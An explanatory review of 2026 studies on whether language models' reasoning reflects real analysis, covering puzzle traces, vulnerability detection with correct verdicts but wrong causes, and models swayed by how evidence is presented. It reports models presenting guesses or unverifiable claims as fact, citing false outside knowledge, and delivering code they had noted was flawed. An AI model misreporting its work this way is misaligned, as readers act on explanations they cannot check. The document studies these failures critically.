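Shojaee and colleagues used a program to check every complete solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a right solution early, then explored wrong ones. With up to four discs in the Tower of Hanoi, later solutions in a trace tended to be less accurate than earlier ones, so the extra reasoning was unnecessary and risked replacing a right answer with a wrong one. On medium puzzles, Claude found right solutions late, after exploring wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it found no right solution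 and often stuck with an early wrong one.

The drop in effort near the point of collapse is harder to explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues warn that total token counts can mislead in their step-by-step version of the puzzle, because an attempt ends at the first mistake and a model that fails early writes little. They therefore also counted tokens per request, which fell too once the puzzle was beyond Gemini's ability. They take this as a sign that the model had in some way recognised that it couldn't solve the puzzle. Lawsen attributes the drop to models cutting their answers short because they expect them to be too long. Token counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

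It is reasonable for a model to give up on an impossible task if its answer makes that clear. Presenting a guess as a solution is a problem because the reader can't see how much work the model skipped.

More effort doesn't necessarily help either. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, each proposing the next few moves. The pair began to struggle at only four discs, fewer than when a single copy worked alone. They kept writing at length and mostly obeyed the rules, but they moved the same discs back and forth without finishing.

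## When a model correctly calls code vulnerable, has it found the real flaw?

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a model that correctly called a C function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line. It pointed to a call to `sprintf`, which writes text into a buffer without checking whether the text fits. The real flaw was in a call the model praised, to `strncpy`, which takes a limit on how many characters to copy. `sprintf` has a bad reputation among C programmers and `strncpy` a somewhat better one, so the model's explanation fits the functions' reputations better than the code.

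This answer would pass a test scored only on verdicts, but a programmer who acted on it would replace `sprintf` and leave the flaw in place.

### Grading the cause as well as the verdict

Lu and colleagues took 114 real flaws from open-source software and paired the vulnerable code for each with its patched version. Their prompts included the functions that call the code, the functions it calls and the data types it uses. The basic prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable and why, and a second prompt also named the type of flaw to look for. Six ordinary and four reasoning-trained models answered both prompts for both versions, for a total of 4,560 answers.

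GPT-5 compiled a reference account of each flaw's root cause from sources such as the public vulnerability report and the code change, then judged whether each model's explanation matched it. On vulnerable code, an answer counted as correct only if both the verdict and the cause were right. On patched code, "safe" counted as correct, and so did "vulnerable" if the explanation showed an understanding of the patch or raised a different, reasonable concern.

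In 725 of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%), the reasoning did not match the real cause. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw. Strong models had the problem too. With the basic prompt, 39 of Grok 4's 128 correct verdicts were for the wrong reason.

The 30.3% is not quite the share of detected flaws that the models misexplained. Only 2,280 answers concerned vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include some "safe" verdicts on patched code. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more direct evidence, though only for one weak model. With the basic prompt, it flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause in under 10%, so it found the real flaw in fewer than one in eight of the functions it correctly called vulnerable.

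The verdicts were also barely better than chance. Half of the code was vulnerable, and the ten models together were right 52.5% of the time. Only 37% of all answers combined a correct verdict with matching reasons. These figures include some very weak models, such as GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with three billion parameters.

Two of the researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements and found that it was wrong in 9.0% of the cases where it reported a mismatch and 1.5% of those where it reported a match. If those rates hold for the correct verdicts, about 29% of them actually give a wrong cause, so grading errors don't explain the result. A harder problem is that real functions can contain more than one flaw, so a model that found a second, genuine flaw in the vulnerable version would still be graded as a mismatch.

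Lu and colleagues compare models using the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of a model's alarms that are right, and recall (R), the share of vulnerable functions it catches.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The *reasoning F1* score counts a flaw as caught only if the model names its root cause. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had ordinary F1 scores of about 60–65%, but reasoning F1 scores between 29% and 50%.

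Naming the type of flaw helped with some types much more than others. For null pointer flaws, where a program uses an address that points to nothing, the share of answers with wrong reasoning fell from 72.5% to 52.0%. For writes outside a buffer, it hardly changed, from 61.9% to 60.9%. This may be because a model that knows to look for a bad write still has to work out the sizes to locate it.

### Recognising the repair

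Lu and colleagues also graded models' answers on pairs of vulnerable and patched code. To pass a pair, a model had to identify the root cause of the flaw in the vulnerable version and reason correctly about the patched one. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 passed fewer than 30% of pairs.

The paper concludes that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the figure is a share of all pairs of vulnerable and patched code, not of the flaws the model found. Suppose a model finds the real cause of 40 flaws out of 100 and understands the patch for 28 of those 40. It passes on 28% of all pairs, but it understands the patch for 70% of the flaws it found. The result shows that models rarely get both versions right, but not which version they fail on.

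### The same flaw in code that looks different

Lu and colleagues switched to small artificial programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection with known flaws, to test meaning-preserving changes. Edits to real software can easily alter a flaw by accident, but these programs are simple enough to check. The researchers chose 100 programs, 20 for each of five types of flaw, and removed comments and names that gave the answer away. They then made 26 kinds of changes, such as renaming variables, splitting loops and adding functions that do nothing useful. The lines that caused the flaw had to stay the same, and every changed program had to compile. Two researchers checked that each program's meaning was preserved.

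One program contains a *use-after-free* flaw, where a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it anyway. In outline, it does this:

```cpp
long* data = new long[100];   // reserve space for 100 numbers
/* ... fill the space ... */
delete[] data;                // release it
printLongLine(data[0]);       // read from it after the release
```

The changed version replaces the size, 100, with `math_func1(100, 4, 4)`, which adds 100 to the difference between 4 and 4 and so still returns 100. Most models found the flaw in the original. In the changed version, Llama 3.1 8B attributed a possible buffer overflow to `math_func1`, which it claimed might return a huge or negative size. DeepSeek-V3 described the program's memory handling as correct. Llama's verdict was still "vulnerable", so a test that checked only verdicts would have missed its mistake.

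The table gives the reasoning F1 for each model, first with the basic prompt and then with the type of flaw named.

| Model | Reasoning-trained | Basic, original | Basic, changed | Type named, original | Type named, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 20.4% | 14.4% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 28.3% | 9.4% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 41.3% | 19.3% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
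| GPT-3.5 | No | 50.5% | 11.9% | 67.3% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 51.8% | 12.0% | 68.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |

With the basic prompt, all four reasoning-trained models beat all six ordinary ones on the original programs. On the changed programs, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each lost about 17 points and still did well, while Gemini and Grok lost about 46 points and ended up level with Claude Sonnet 4, which had started far behind them. So when a reasoning-trained model explains a flaw well in familiar-looking code, that is weak evidence that it will explain the same flaw when the code looks different.

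A hint naming the type of flaw roughly halved the average loss, from 26.7 points to 14.5. With it, Gemini's score on the changed programs rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Gemini could evidently still trace the flaw through the altered code, but without the hint it often failed to identify which problem mattered. QwQ, however, lost more with the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, when given the hint, scored higher on the changed programs than on the originals, and Lu and colleagues found that it explicitly recognised the inserted edits.

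The samples are small. The scores imply that about half of the programs were vulnerable, so one program changes recall by about two percentage points. Differences of a few points mean little, but a fall of 46 points is far too large to be due to chance.

### Prompted and trained reasoning on the same code

This comparison can't show what reasoning training adds beyond a step-by-step prompt. The ordinary models are mostly smaller or older, and both prompts asked them for reasons, so every condition included an explanation. The most closely matched models in the table are DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. R1 scored much higher on the original programs and kept over three-quarters of its score after the changes, while V3 kept less than a quarter.

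Lu and colleagues ran a more useful comparison as a baseline for a training method of their own. They used another 114 code samples from real software and tested two small models with and without trained reasoning. One prompt simply asked for a verdict and reasons, and the other told the model to work step by step. These are the reasoning F1 scores:

| Model and prompt | Ordinary, simple | Ordinary, step by step | Trained reasoning, simple | Trained reasoning, step by step |
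|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic | 53.9% | 65.7% | 63.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, type named | 58.5% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, basic | 38.7% | 39.6% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, type named | 53.7% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% |

For Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt, asking the model to work in steps helped about as much as trained reasoning, and combining the two added little. For the Llama model, neither made any real difference. The ordinary Qwen3-8B may have narrowed the gap by reasoning in its answers, as it does on mathematics problems, but these results still give no sign that trained reasoning reliably improves the explanation of a flaw. The large advantage of the reasoning-trained models on the Juliet programs may come as much from their size and age as from their training.

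### Where the explanations go wrong

Lu and colleagues read the flawed explanations in their sample of 400 answers and sorted the errors into 12 types. GPT-5 then classified all 2,846 answers with mismatched reasoning, and its labels agreed fairly well with the human ones.

The table below applies the main types to the `store_name` function from the first section. The function's flaw is that nothing compares `n` with the 32-byte size of `name`. The wrong claims are invented.

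| Type of error | Wrong claim about `store_name` | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring contrary evidence | The copy can read past the end of the packet. | The second `if` prevents this. |
| Taking a familiar feature for the cause | The function is vulnerable because it uses `memcpy`. | `memcpy` is safe here whenever `n` is below 32. |
| Starting from a false premise | Senders are always trusted programs, so names will be short. | Nothing in the code limits who can send a packet. |
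| Losing track of data | `n` is a fixed number that the sender can't affect. | The sender sets `n` with the first byte. |
| Misreading which path runs | If `n` is too big for the packet, the copy happens anyway. | The function returns before the copy. |
| Misreading an operation in the function | `n` is a signed integer, so the sender can make it negative. | `n` comes from an unsigned byte and is between 0 and 255. |
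| Misreading another function | `memcpy` stops when `name` is full. | `memcpy` copies `n` bytes whatever the size of `name`. |

Four of these claims lead to the correct verdict. The one about negative numbers is the most misleading, because signed lengths cause flaws in other programs. A programmer who believed it would add a check for negative values, and a 200-byte name would still overflow the buffer.

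Misreading the code and faulty logic were the most common errors in every model. DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence in 109 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 misread an operation within a function in 66. Models invented variables or calls less often, with 21 cases in Grok 4. The errors tended to occur together, because a model that misread a branch would often base its next claim on the mistake.

Only the table row about `memcpy` as a cause shows surface description. The other rows show attempts at analysis that contain a false step. These errors are harder to catch than invented code because they refer to real lines, and a reader has to check what those lines do.

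### Newer models on 64 use-after-free flaws

Most of the models Lu and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, tested more recent ones, though not the strongest now available. Two security experts read four models' free-form explanations of 64 functions with use-after-free flaws and their patched versions. The false positive rate is the share of patched functions that a model wrongly flagged as vulnerable.

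| Model | Correct verdicts | Named the right type of flaw | False positive rate | Flagged both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 46% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 74% | 58% |

The paper's text says that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in its table is 58%.

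These numbers imply that GPT-5.5 judged both functions correctly in about 25% of pairs, about the same as tossing a coin for each function. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so accuracy is the average of the success rates on vulnerable and patched functions. GPT-5.5 called 51% of the patched functions safe and had 60% accuracy, so it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. It flagged both versions in 44% of pairs, which leaves about 25% where it flagged only the vulnerable one. The same calculation gives 23% for GPT-5.6-sol, 22% for Sonnet 5 and 8% for Gemma.

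GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions but named use-after-free in only 16%. When it correctly called code vulnerable, it named the right type of flaw less than a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6-sol and Sonnet 5 did so at similar rates, and Gemma did so about one time in twenty.

The type of flaw is only a rough guide to whether a model found the cause. A model might describe the right lines and use a different label, for example by calling the flaw a timing problem when bad timing is what leads to the early release. The opposite can also happen, as in this simplified version of an example from Hu and colleagues:

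```c
cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {       /* nobody else is using e */
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
    audit_log(key, e->name);
}
```

The first comment is out of date. `cache_remove` only removes the entry from an index and does not free its memory. A model that relied on the comment treated `e` as already freed by the second line and reported a use-after-free there. The actual use-after-free is in the last call, which reads `e->name` after the program has freed `e`. The model got the verdict and the bug type right but the location wrong. A second model, acting as judge, missed the error because it also relied on the comment.

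### False claims and claims nobody can check

One of the two other problems the experts recorded was citing outside knowledge that turned out to be false. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. In one case it flagged both versions of a Linux function and cited an entry from CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, but according to Hu and colleagues the entry described a different defect. GPT-5.5 cited outside knowledge in only 2% of its answers and the other two models never did, so this finding applies to Sonnet 5, not to language models in general.

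The other problem is that models rely on claims about code they have not seen. This happened in 19% of GPT-5.5's answers, 22% of Gemma's, 28% of GPT-5.6-sol's and 34% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 declared one Linux function safe because the system supposedly always passes it valid data, and described this as "an accepted kernel convention". The claim may well be true, but neither the model nor a reader could confirm it from the prompt, which did not include the code that calls the function.

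The paper's abstract combines the two problems, reporting that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because even if every such claim by GPT-5.5 had accompanied a correct verdict, the share would be about 35%.

In a larger experiment, Hu and colleagues gave 1,468 functions to six models. All six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, but there were only 37 real flaws that all six missed. The shared false alarms are most likely due to something in the code that looks dangerous. An automated checker found errors in the models' reasoning about as often when their verdicts were correct as when they were wrong.

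### What detectors learn from examples

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested what models learn when they are trained to detect vulnerable code. They trained five open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on vulnerable functions mixed with safe ones. In one version of the training data, the safe functions were unrelated code. In the other, they were patched versions of the vulnerable functions. Some models learned to give only a verdict, while others also learned from explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote after seeing the correct answer.

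Models trained on unrelated safe code appeared to do well when the test also used unrelated safe code. Those that gave only a verdict flagged 80–85% of vulnerable functions and 22–30% of safe ones. Huang and colleagues then tested the same models on patched functions. The table shows the share of vulnerable and patched functions that each model flagged.

| Model | Verdict only, vulnerable | Verdict only, patched | With reasoning, vulnerable | With reasoning, patched |
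|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.8% | 94.4% | 64.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 96.9% | 95.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97.4% | 94.8% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The models that gave only a verdict flagged nearly every function as vulnerable. They had learned to recognise the kind of function that tends to have flaws, and a patched function is still of that kind, so they flagged patched functions too. Their F1 scores of 72–73% show how misleading that measure can be, because a program that called every function vulnerable would score about the same on this test.

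Learning from explanations lowered the false positive rate to 40–65%, and Huang and colleagues conclude from this that it reduces the problem, but recall fell almost as much. The gap between recall and the false positive rate is a better measure of whether a model can tell a flaw from its repair, and it grew only from about 2–3 points to 3–6. The models flagged less code as vulnerable but did not get much better at choosing which code to flag. Small models deciding whether to refuse requests changed in much the same way when researchers made them think about safety.

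Training on patched functions helped more than training on explanations. Models trained on vulnerable-patched pairs had a gap of 5–11 points when they gave only a verdict, and 3–7 points when explanations were added. Explanations also made the models more stable under meaning-preserving changes. F1 started lower with explanations but mostly fell by about one point or less, compared with 4–7 points without them.

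Before the study's extra training, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode flagged 28% of the vulnerable functions and 25% of the patched ones. Its original reasoning training therefore left it flagging few functions and barely able to tell the vulnerable ones from the patched ones.

Wrong labels in the data probably make all of these models look worse than they are. Researchers collected the functions automatically from software updates that fixed flaws, and such updates often change other things too. Huang and colleagues say only that more than half of the labels are correct in each of their three sources. If a function labelled "vulnerable" never had a flaw, even careful analysis can't distinguish it from its "patched" version. But wrong labels can't explain why the same models did so well at distinguishing vulnerable functions from unrelated code. They must have relied on features that vulnerable functions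 share with their patched versions.

### Mentioning security while writing insecure code

A model may discuss security at length in its trace without this affecting the code it then writes. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning-trained models 173 programming tasks from the CWEval and SecCodeBench collections. They tested whether each program worked and whether it was secure, and searched the traces for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab".

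Of the programs that worked, 13–36% failed a security test on CWEval and 43–61% failed one on SecCodeBench, depending on the model. Of the reasoning traces behind insecure programs, 17–67% mentioned security on CWEval and 23–55% did on SecCodeBench. Among traces that mentioned security, 5–61% still led to insecure code.

Whether a trace mentioned security did give some indication of whether the program was secure. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, traces for secure programs mentioned security at least as often as those for insecure ones, with a gap of up to 29 percentage points. But this is a correlation based on a keyword search. A trace can address a security problem without using either keyword, and some tasks may be both easier to secure and more likely to prompt a mention of security.

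A model can make a correct observation and then fail to use it in its code. In one example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to write code that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Early in its trace, it wrote that the characters `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but the code it then drafted checked only for slashes and empty text. It reviewed the draft, judged the checks sufficient and delivered the code unchanged. An attacker could enter `evil.com#` as the prefix. The `#` ends the part of the address that names the website, so the program would contact the attacker's site instead of the trusted one.

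The models had the chance to check their code before delivering it. Across the six models, 52–100% of the lines in the final program had already appeared word for word in the trace, and the models then wrote between about 200 and 6,000 more tokens on average before delivering the program. In the Qwen example, the model had listed the dangerous characters but never compared its draft with that list, so its review comes closer to describing the draft than to analysing it.

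### Missing context

A human analyst would rarely judge a function from a short extract. Whether code is safe can depend on what calls it and what those callers have already checked, so some of these tests may not include enough code to determine the answer.

This objection partly applies to the audit by Hu and colleagues, because their models saw only selected code and had to guess what the rest did. In the larger experiment, the effect was clearest for flaws where a program never releases a resource such as an open file. The models flagged 75% of the functions with this flaw but also 73% of the safe ones. Nobody could tell from the extract whether another part of the program releases the resource.

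The objection about missing context is weaker against Lu and colleagues, who included the calling functions, called functions and data types in their prompts. The models they tested still passed fewer than 30% of pairs. Their small Juliet programs are self-contained, so missing context can't explain why scores fell after meaning-preserving changes. It also can't explain claims that the extract contradicts, such as that a check is missing when it appears two lines above.

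More context does seem to help when a model can choose what to look at. Lu and colleagues also tested two coding agents, which can search a whole software project on their own. Claude Code reached a reasoning F1 of 78.5% and OpenAI's Codex 81.4%, compared with 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fixed prompt. Lu and colleagues do not say which test set the agents used, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The agents may also have done better because their underlying models were stronger, not because they had more context.

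A model that lacks context can be excused for a wrong verdict, but not for presenting a guess as a fact. An analyst who saw only the call to `cache_remove` could say that the code is vulnerable if that function releases the entry, and that this needs checking. A programmer can act on that answer even if the guess is wrong. The models that Hu and colleagues audited often didn't state the condition, so readers couldn't tell which part of the explanation still needed checking.

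## Do models weigh the substance of evidence or its presentation?

A claim often comes with signs of quality, such as a large sample, an expert's name or a note that somebody has already checked it. These signs are some evidence of quality, but they are easy to fake. A careful reader should notice when the signs conflict with the substance, for example when a source reports more precision than its data allow. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice such conflicts when several sources disagree.

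### One analyst against three other sources

In the main scenario, the model reads a chat thread at an investment firm, where colleagues are trying to estimate what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and the firm's analyst each give a figure, and the model must then give a single estimate. Two parallel scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, all with trained reasoning switched on. The main results come from threads where the analyst disagrees with everyone else.

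The analyst's message had six versions. One gave only the estimate. Three described a suitable method, one with valid statistics, one with impossible statistics and one with none. The last two used technical jargon to describe a method that didn't suit the task, one with statistics and one without.

In the customer scenario, the analyst has data on 2,400 accounts and finds that 75% stay. The valid version gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sample, of 72–78%. The impossible version gives 74.97–75.03%, which is only 0.06 points wide. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage shows why that can't be right:

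√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 1.7 percentage points, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7% and be about 3.5 points wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval 58 times narrower would need more than 3,300 times as much data, or about 8 million accounts.

The advertising error is harder to spot. The analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that showed advertisements in seven of 14 regions, but the test cannot produce a p-value that small. There are 3,432 ways to choose the seven regions, and the test compares the actual result with the results of all those choices, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

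In the disease scenario, the analyst reports an implausibly high correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley call it impossible because such noisy measurements shouldn't correlate above about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations above that limit, up to 0.87.

### How far the model follows the analyst

Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with a *source preference index*:

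index = (estimate − consensus) / (source's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the consensus and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. In one thread the consensus was about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Sonnet wrote in its trace that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, then settled on an estimate of around 52–55%. Taking the midpoint, 53.5, the index is

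(53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28.5 / −33 ≈ 0.86

Sonnet had moved 86% of the way towards a source whose statistics it had just doubted.

A bare estimate had little influence. Describing a suitable method and giving valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average. Jargon about an unsuitable method added almost nothing, so technical language alone had little effect. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest shifted the index by only 0.018, although a careful reader might care about such a conflict.

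A message with impossible statistics is best compared with the same message without any statistics. A model can reasonably give the source some weight, since the analyst's method and data may still be good, but an impossible number is no reason to give it more. Adding impossible statistics raised the index by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. If the index were 0.40 without statistics and 0.50 with valid ones, it would be about 0.47 with impossible ones.

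### The same claim on its own

To test whether the models could recognise the errors at all, Pradhan and Goley showed them only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review. A model judge checked whether each review named the specific error, because all six models also criticised every valid claim.

| Scenario | Error | Reviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Interval too narrow | 95–100% |
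| Disease | Correlation too high | 75–97% in five models, 20% in GPT-5.4 |
| Advertising | p-value too small | 0–23% |

The models could therefore recognise most of the errors in two of the scenarios. They mostly couldn't recognise the errors in the advertising scenario, so it isn't evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the other sources, because the review prompt changed the task as well as removing them. A person asked to look for mistakes will find more of them than a person asked for a quick estimate.

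The 74% is an average over three scenarios with very different results. In the customer scenario, where the error is easiest to see, the strongest models discounted the impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence. For Opus, this share was 72% when the analyst gave valid statistics and 60% when the statistics were impossible or absent. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, so all three models gave the impossible interval almost no weight.

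In another test, the models had to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate. In the customer scenario, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics, 94% with none and 52% with impossible ones. In the disease scenario, it chose the analyst 100% of the time with the implausible correlation, although it had identified that error in 96% of its reviews. The disease scenario, where the statistic is doubtful but not strictly impossible, therefore provides the best evidence that models fail to use what they know.

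### Doubts that change little

A model judge also read the traces from threads with impossible statistics, except GPT-5.4's, which are not available to users. In the customer scenario, the models questioned the interval in 12–29% of traces, depending on the model, but still endorsed the analyst in 48–77% of those. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the statistic in fewer than 7% of traces, and endorsed the analyst in most of those too. Opus, for example, called one interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it exactly.

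These labels are approximate. One of the researchers hand-labelled 100 traces from all versions of the message and agreed with the judge on 81 about whether the trace questioned the statistic. The judge found an endorsement in 92 of the 100. Questioning the interval was therefore associated with less trust in the analyst, but often not enough to change the verdict.

Pradhan and Goley compared four models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the analyst's presentation had more effect on Sonnet, Opus and especially Qwen, and slightly less on Haiku. Thinking did not help any of them separate valid from impossible statistics. The paper reports that the index differed by no more than 0.03 between valid and impossible statistics in either mode, although its baseline figures show a difference of 0.08 for Sonnet.

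Reward training did not help much either. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo at successive stages of its training. The index was 0.02 higher for valid statistics than for impossible ones before reward training, and 0.06 higher by the end. The difference between a suitable and an unsuitable method rose from 0.44 to 0.61. This makes sense if training rewards models for calculating correctly from the numbers in a question, since such questions rarely contain numbers the model should reject.

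They also looked for the information inside Qwen and OLMo. A probe trained on one scenario could tell suitable from unsuitable methods in another. A probe for valid statistics also worked across scenarios when the model was given the claim alone, but fell to near chance when other sources were present. Such a probe therefore found no general signal for bad numbers in that setting. The information wasn't necessarily absent, because a probe trained and tested only on the customer scenario still separated the two kinds of interval almost perfectly in OLMo.

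### Telling the model what to check

Asking the models to think critically about all the sources made no real difference. Pradhan and Goley then gave them a checklist that named the relevant checks, such as whether the interval's width fits the sample size, and told them to give less weight to any source that failed. They conclude that the checklist made the models more distrustful of sources in general, not better at telling good sources from bad ones. The table shows the index before and after adding the checklist, calculated from the changes they report.

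| Model | Impossible, before | Impossible, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The general distrust is clear in Sonnet, where the influence of valid statistics fell by 0.30. But the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models. In GPT-5.4, the influence of valid statistics hardly changed, while that of impossible ones fell by almost half. So the conclusion that no prompt produced discernment is too strong. The practical problem is that whoever wrote the checklist already knew which errors to expect, and most of the models still gave impossible statistics considerable weight.

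### Recognising the better source and following it

Later models vary widely in whether they side with the source they recognise as having the better record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has been right more often. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it would support. Then they swapped the two records and left everything else the same. The table shows how much the swap changed the models' choices.

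| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B identified that source almost perfectly but then ignored the difference in records. A low figure doesn't always indicate carelessness, because these scenarios have no single right answer. GPT-5.4 gave much more weight to whether several reports came from independent observations, also a sensible consideration, while GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to that.

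Instructions helped more here than in the workplace experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models the evidence as a structured record, then added an explicit principle for weighing it. Adding the principle increased the effect of a source's history by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other.

Neither study used security material, so applying the results to threat reports, in which security companies describe attacks and suggest who was behind them, is an inference. A model that combines several conflicting reports has a similar task to the one in the chat thread, and someone who wanted to mislead it could invent a precise detection rate. But threat reports may contain different kinds of evidence, and nobody has shown that the 74% figure applies to them.

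### Code from an expert and code from a beginner

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from code review. The researchers kept the code the same and changed only the text around it. They tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, their 435 harmless counterparts, and about 2,200 vulnerable Java and Python functions.

They tested three kinds of cue, each with a reassuring and an alarming version:

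- **Author:** the code came from a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, or from a newly hired junior developer.
- **Framing:** the prompt stressed that recognising safe code avoids delays, or that missing a flaw can lead to a serious breach.
- **Anchor:** an automated analysis had already marked the code as safe, or as vulnerable.

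The table shows the percentage of vulnerable C and C++ functions each model caught with the alarming version, minus the percentage it caught with the reassuring one. A negative figure means the model caught more with the reassuring version.

| Model | Author | Framing | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 36 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 35 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 26 | 28 |
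| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 30 | −9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 |

Framing was the strongest cue overall and the only one that moved every model in the expected direction. Its effect came almost entirely from the reassuring version, which lowered recall by about 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt. The warning about breaches changed little, presumably because a model looking for flaws already treats flaws as serious.

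The three commercial models, in the last three rows, mostly ignored the author's reputation. Claude's figure of −1 is misleading, though, because the author cue changed its verdict on 27 of the vulnerable functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Even a reputation that had nothing to do with security swayed the open models. On average, they responded more strongly to a contrast between a prolific contributor and a newcomer whose inefficient code had been rejected.

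A cue can be useful information, so responding to it isn't always a mistake. A human reviewer might look harder at a beginner's code, and a warning about false alarms is some reason to demand stronger evidence. Shahriar and colleagues answer that a closer look should find more real flaws without raising more false alarms. But in their results, the false positive rate rose and fell with recall, and by almost exactly as much.

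That pattern partly reflects how poor the models were at the task to begin with. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 flagged 90% of the vulnerable functions and 86% of the harmless ones, and Llama 4 flagged 91% of both. A model that can barely tell the two apart can only flag more of both or fewer of both, so the experiment doesn't show how the cues would affect a detector that works well. It also doesn't show whether a reasoning trace would have protected the models from the cues, because the prompt told them not to explain their thinking and limited their explanations to 10 words.

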